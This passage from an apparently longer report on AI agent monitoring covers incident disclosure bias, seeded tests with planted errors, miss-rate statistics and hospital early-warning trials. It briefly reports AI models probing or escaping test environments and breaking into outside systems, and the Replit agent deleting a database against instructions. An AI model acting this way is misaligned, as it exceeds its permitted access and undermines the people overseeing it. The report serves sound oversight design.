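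The same post describes a classifier that looks in real time for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike the review that found the police tip, the classifier can prevent harm because it acts before the model's request reaches another system. The post's description doesn't establish how many real attempts the classifier has stopped or missed.

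### How failures become public

All of these cases became public because someone chose to disclose them. Lemkin posted about Replit on social media, Rudge went to the press, and insiders spoke to the Financial Times. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts. A fault that a company notices within an hour and quietly fixes rarely becomes news. Amazon says it has formally reviewed its operational errors for more than two decades, including errors that never affected customers, but outsiders see very few of the results.

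Public cases therefore give a distorted picture of how often monitoring works. The table uses invented figures to compare good and poor monitoring in a year with 1,000 AI faults.

| | Good monitoring | Poor monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught early | 900 | 100 |
| Faults missed | 100 | 900 |
| Catches that become public | 18 (2 percent) | 20 (20 percent) |
| Misses that become public | 50 (50 percent) | 18 (2 percent) |
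| Success rate among public cases | 26 percent | 53 percent |
| True success rate | 90 percent | 10 percent |

Someone who read only the public cases would think the poor monitoring worked twice as well. Companies in the first world say little about the faults they catch, and the harm from those they miss is conspicuous. In the second, companies advertise their catches, and most missed faults go unnoticed. The police tip could easily have gone unnoticed too, but Anthropic searched its transcripts and published what it found. A company that does this can look worse than one that never searches.

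Public cases are also difficult to count consistently. GeekWire reports that numerous outlets picked up the Financial Times story about Kiro, so counting articles would count the same report many times. The AI Incident Database avoids this problem for the cases it includes by grouping reports by incident. For example, it lists the Replit deletion as one incident, dated July 18, 2025.

Even then, people may disagree about whether AI caused an incident. In March, Fortune (2026) summarized another Financial Times report, this time about outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon had reportedly described a "trend of incidents" related partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from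 an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Whether this counts as an AI failure depends on the definition.

### Mechanisms and rates

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. The police tip shows that a complete transcript can go unread for 72 days, and the Replit case shows that an agent can delete a database despite an instruction to change nothing. The Copilot faults and the LiteLLM attacks show that logs can omit files and that a gateway can expose credentials. A company can check whether its own systems would allow the same failures. But five cases can't show how common these failures are, even if every detail is correct.

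Calculating a rate requires knowing how often AI systems ran without causing harm, and no public record contains that number for companies in general. Anthropic came unusually close to providing it for its own tests, but the calculation would still be difficult with its figures.

After its models broke into other organizations' systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

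Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

First search: 3 / 141,000 ≈ 1 in 47,000

Wider search: 4 / 481,000,000 ≈ 1 in 120 million

The second rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first, although it includes the same three incidents and one more. Most of the additional transcripts came from work in which a break-in was much less likely, or impossible. The first denominator is closer to what a security team would want, but it was incomplete. Both rates also depend on how severe an incident must be for Anthropic to count it, and the company considers the police tip significantly less severe than these four.

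Another company could not use either figure to predict how its own agents would behave. All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, which mistakenly gave the models a connection to the open internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic builds into its released products. An accounts department would need a different denominator, such as the number of times its agent could have changed a supplier's bank details.

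## How to test whether monitoring reduces risk

An accounts department has to measure for itself how often its agent enters wrong bank details and nobody corrects them. Before it relies on a monitoring product to limit these errors, it needs evidence on five points.

| What the company needs | How the accounts department could check | Result that should lower its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of AI activity that doesn't come from the product | List the agents in network records and model providers' invoices | An agent that is missing from the log |
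| Seeded tests, meaning harmless events that someone plants on purpose | Enter wrong account numbers for dummy suppliers | A planted error that nobody corrects |
| The time from event to intervention | Note when each planted error went in and when someone corrected it | A correction that comes after the payment |
| A named person or a program that can stop the agent | Ask the night-shift analyst to suspend it | The analyst has to wait for a manager |
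| Limits that still hold when detection fails | Try to make the agent exceed its daily cap on record changes | The agent exceeds the cap |

A second inventory will also miss some agents, but comparing two separate lists gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose 80 agents appear in the product's log, 50 in network records, and 40 in both. The log therefore contains 40 of the 50 agents in the network records, or 80 percent. If it contains the same share of all agents, the company has about 100 (80 / 0.80). The two lists together contain 90, so about 10 agents are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because agents that are hard to find in one source are often hard to find in the other.

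### Sixty planted errors

Suppose the department plants 60 wrong account numbers at random times over three months, and staff correct all 60 before any payment goes out. They may have been lucky, so the true miss rate could be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 60 catches in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. To find the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, the department sets that chance to 5 percent:

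(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If monitoring catches all 60 test cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 5 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, 60 catches in a row would happen less than one time in 20. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* when *n* tests produce no misses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

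| Planted errors, all caught | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 10 percent |
| 60 | 4.9 percent | 5 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 1 percent |

The number of tests the department needs depends on how much risk it accepts. If its agent gets 50 account numbers wrong a year and the department accepts 5 going uncorrected, it can tolerate a miss rate of 10 percent. A test with 30 planted errors would be enough if the monitoring caught them all. With 60 planted errors, one miss would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 7.7 percent, and three would put it at about 12 percent, above the limit.

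### Errors that nobody thought to plant

The upper bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. Suppose all 60 planted errors were single wrong digits from letters in a familiar format, but a fifth of the agent's real errors come from foreign letters that the product can't read. Staff could catch every planted error and still miss at least a fifth of the real ones.

The department can plant 60 errors of each kind it knows about, drawing on past mistakes and suppliers' complaints. To find kinds it doesn't know about, it can phone the suppliers behind a random sample of real changes. This takes more calls because most real changes are correct, but it can find errors nobody expected. Neither method shows much about whether monitoring would catch a determined attacker, who may look for whatever the tests left out.

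The company should also plant errors at different times of day, because planting them all at 10 in the morning doesn't test the night shift. Staff shouldn't be able to recognize a test, so the dummy suppliers need ordinary names and realistic letters. The suppliers' bank accounts should belong to the company, so that if staff miss an error, the money goes back to the company.

Seeded tests can measure reviewers as well as software. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts was a test of this kind.

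### Stopping the agent in time

A test should count as a success only if someone prevents the harm. Suppose the product flags all 60 planted errors, a detection rate of 100 percent, but 18 payments go out before anyone corrects the record. The company's prevention rate is then 70 percent.

Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they identify five preconditions for it to work. The department can use these preconditions to sort its 18 failures (an invented figure).

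| Precondition | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has the right information | 6 | The alert didn't include the supplier's letter |
| The reviewer notices it | 4 | The alert stayed unopened beneath newer ones |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | 3 | The analyst took the change for a routine update |
| The reviewer is able to act | 4 | The analyst had no permission to freeze a payment |
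| A workable intervention exists | 1 | The bank couldn't recall the transfer |

Including the letter in the alert and letting the analyst freeze payments could fix up to 10 of these failures, while a faster product would fix none of them.

The framework came out of a research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried a planning template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the decision to the other. This suggests the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but the exercise didn't measure whether harm fell.

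Gaube and colleagues also accept that people may not be able to oversee several interacting agents in real time. If so, the company has to set limits in advance. For example, it could let an agent change at most 20 supplier records a day and send no more than $5,000 to a changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. Even if every alert failed, at most $100,000 could go to the wrong accounts because of one day's changes.

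The company also has to decide what happens when the monitoring stops working. Equifax's inspection device let encrypted traffic through uninspected after its certificate expired. The company could instead revoke an agent's permission to edit records whenever the monitoring product stops reporting. This is safer, but each fault in the product would interrupt legitimate work.

### Comparing outcomes before and after

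A company also wants to know whether the product has reduced the number of wrong account numbers. Suppose the department had 50 in the year before it adopted the product and 30 in the year after. The fall of 20 is unlikely to be luck, because it is more than twice the standard error of about 9 (√(50 + 30)). In a department a tenth of the size, a fall from 5 to 3 could easily be luck.

Something other than the product may have caused the fall. The vendor may have improved the model, or suppliers may have changed banks less often. If the company bought the product after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better anyway.

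Adopting a monitoring product can also change how often staff record the harm it is meant to reduce. A hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, combined a standard treatment plan for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with dashboards based on an AI classifier. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that deaths among patients whom the classifier flagged fell on wards with the system but not on control wards. However, staff on the wards with the system also began recording sepsis more often. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20 percent. If staff then record 50 milder cases, all of whom survive, the rate falls to 13 percent without any lives being saved. Better recording could have exaggerated the benefit in Lausanne in a similar way, although the classifier flagged patients using its own criteria.

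A company can avoid this problem by measuring errors the same way throughout, such as by phoning the same number of randomly chosen suppliers each month. It should also compare the department with one that hasn't adopted the product. If errors fell from 50 to 30 in the first department and from 50 to 40 in the second, the product may have reduced errors by 10, assuming both departments would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A Canadian hospital study listed in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* used this design to compare general medical wards that received alerts with specialist wards that didn't.

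A staggered rollout is more reliable. A company with 12 departments could switch the product on in two of them each month, in random order. Until the last month, some departments would have it and others wouldn't, so a new version of the model would affect both groups. The random order would also keep managers from starting with the most careful departments. The comparison could still understate the benefit if staff told colleagues in other departments which errors to look for.

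A company could separate the value of alerts from the value of records by logging every department's activity but sending alerts to only some departments. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a planned trial of this kind, in which 200 hospital patients wear the same sensors but only half are in the group with alerts. A company should restrict such an experiment to errors it can reverse, because it would be deliberately withholding warnings.

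### What hospital early-warning systems have achieved

Hospitals have tested monitoring this way, measuring deaths as the outcome. Their early-warning systems use patients' records to estimate who is getting worse, then alert staff.

Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues tested a sepsis alert on about 60,000 patients in 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. Each ward's software generated alerts silently until a randomly assigned date, when staff began to see them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that staff had training in how to respond and that hospitals expected them to acknowledge alerts. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that the alerts reduced deaths in the hospital within 90 days. Patients with an alert were also more likely to get a relevant blood test and intravenous fluids. This is good evidence for combining monitoring with a response,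 because the software was already identifying patients before staff could see the alerts.

The benefit may be smaller than it sounds. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the published article for not discussing how small the reduction was in absolute terms. For example, a fall in the death rate from 3.0 to 2.7 percent is a relative reduction of 10 percent but prevents only 3 deaths per 1,000 patients. The trial also didn't count deaths after patients left the hospital.

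Another randomized trial tested a system called CONCERN in 74 hospital units, covering about 60,000 admissions. The software uses nurses' notes and how often they check on a patient to infer when they are worried. It shows the whole care team an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

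*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarizes two smaller randomized trials, which suggest that the response to an alert matters. In one, with 598 emergency patients, the software flagged possible sepsis and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an alert shortened the median wait for antibiotics only from 50 to 46 minutes. The pharmacist may explain part of the difference, but the Thai hospital was already much faster, so it had less room to improve.

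The wider evidence is much less clear. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomized trials and found no clear effect on deaths or emergency transfers to intensive care. For predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 2.31. These models could therefore save many patients or do harm. The main analysis of deaths had only 13,716 observations, too few to include all the patients from either of the large trials. The review also lists a correction to the CONCERN trial, so that trial's exact figures should be read with some caution.

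Weaker studies tend to make early-warning systems look more effective. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* reviewed 20 studies of a widely used score based on vital signs. Before-and-after studies without a control group showed an apparent reduction in deaths, but the cluster-randomized trial and the other studies with comparison groups showed no improvement. Hospitals nevertheless adopted such systems quickly. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, hundreds of hospitals use one model sold by Epic, a maker of medical-record software, although few rigorous studies have measured how early-warning systems affect patients.

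A company should be careful about applying the favorable hospital results to AI agents. Patients often deteriorate over hours with nurses nearby, but an agent can finish a harmful action in seconds. The results are more relevant to harms that build up slowly.

### Better compliance without fewer deaths

A trial can also show that staff follow a rule more closely without showing any benefit. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomized 66 emergency physicians in San Diego into two groups. A language model checked whether each sepsis patient's care had met a 63-step federal quality measure. One group received an email about the result soon after the patient left, and the other received the hospital's usual, much less frequent feedback.

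Compliance was 82.9 percent with the emails and 70.1 percent without them. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly.

The largest improvement was in a requirement that physicians either give a set volume of fluid or document a good reason to give less. More patients in the email group received the full volume, but the difference was not significant, so part of the improvement may have come from better documentation. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a review that found no strong evidence that meeting the measure improves survival.

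With only 301 patients, the trial can't rule out a benefit. If 10 percent of patients normally die and the emails halved that, a trial of this size would still miss the effect more often than not. The result is a reason not to use compliance as a substitute for outcomes.

### Letting staff change what doesn't work

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* looks at why some companies are better than others at getting the intended results from their practices. The study used 81 interviews and 70 documents to compare social responsibility projects at two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company. Five of seven projects achieved their purpose at one mining company and the water utility, compared with one of six at the other two companies.

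The more successful companies let local managers find out what a project was achieving and change the project in response. The less successful ones collected information centrally and tried to standardize their practices. One of these had partnered with local authorities to benefit people near a mine. The company obeyed the law and paid its taxes, but the authorities were corrupt and most of the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died.

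The researchers judged success by what managers and the intended beneficiaries thought, not by measured outcomes. The two groups disagreed on three projects, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries each time. Four companies are also too few to rule out other explanations, and none of the projects involved AI.

The finding still fits the supplier case. A clerk who discovers that most errors come from scanned letters could add an alert rule for scans, then plant 30 scanned letters to see if it works. Head office might prefer identical rules everywhere, because outsiders find local experiments harder to assess. Head office could instead have every department phone a random sample of suppliers in the same way, and let each department choose its own alert rules.

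### What the tests cost

Testing mostly takes staff time. If each planted error takes 20 minutes to prepare, investigate and remove, 60 errors take 20 hours. Phoning 600 suppliers for 10 minutes each takes 100 hours. If the product also flags 3 percent of 10,000 harmless changes, and each false alarm takes 10 minutes, that adds 50 hours a year. Altogether, this is about a month's work for one person, which may be worthwhile for an agent that handles payments but not for one that corrects spelling.

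False alarms do less harm when there are few enough for staff to check properly. *Real-time automatic hospital-wide surveillance of nosocomial infections and outbreaks* describes a Chinese hospital where the daily rate of infection alerts was about 2 percent, so staff could check every alert during their normal work. A company that narrows its rules for this reason should repeat its seeded tests to see whether the narrower rules miss more errors.

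Monitoring also intrudes on employees, whose prompts may contain private information. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of activity could help others identify a user, according to research on AI agents that Rao and colleagues cite. Companies can reduce the intrusion by keeping prompts for less time and letting fewer people read them. Seeded tests with dummy suppliers expose no real supplier's data, but they record how employees perform. If managers punish analysts for missed tests, staff have a reason to warn each other when a test is under way. Reporting results by shift instead of by person would reduce that pressure.

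The tests can also become a formality. A security team that designs its own tests, and whose bonus depends on passing them, has a reason to plant obvious errors, so someone outside the team should choose the errors and regularly add new kinds. The phone calls provide a separate check. If staff catch all 60 planted errors but the calls reveal two wrong numbers among 600 real changes, the planted errors are probably too easy or of the wrong kind.
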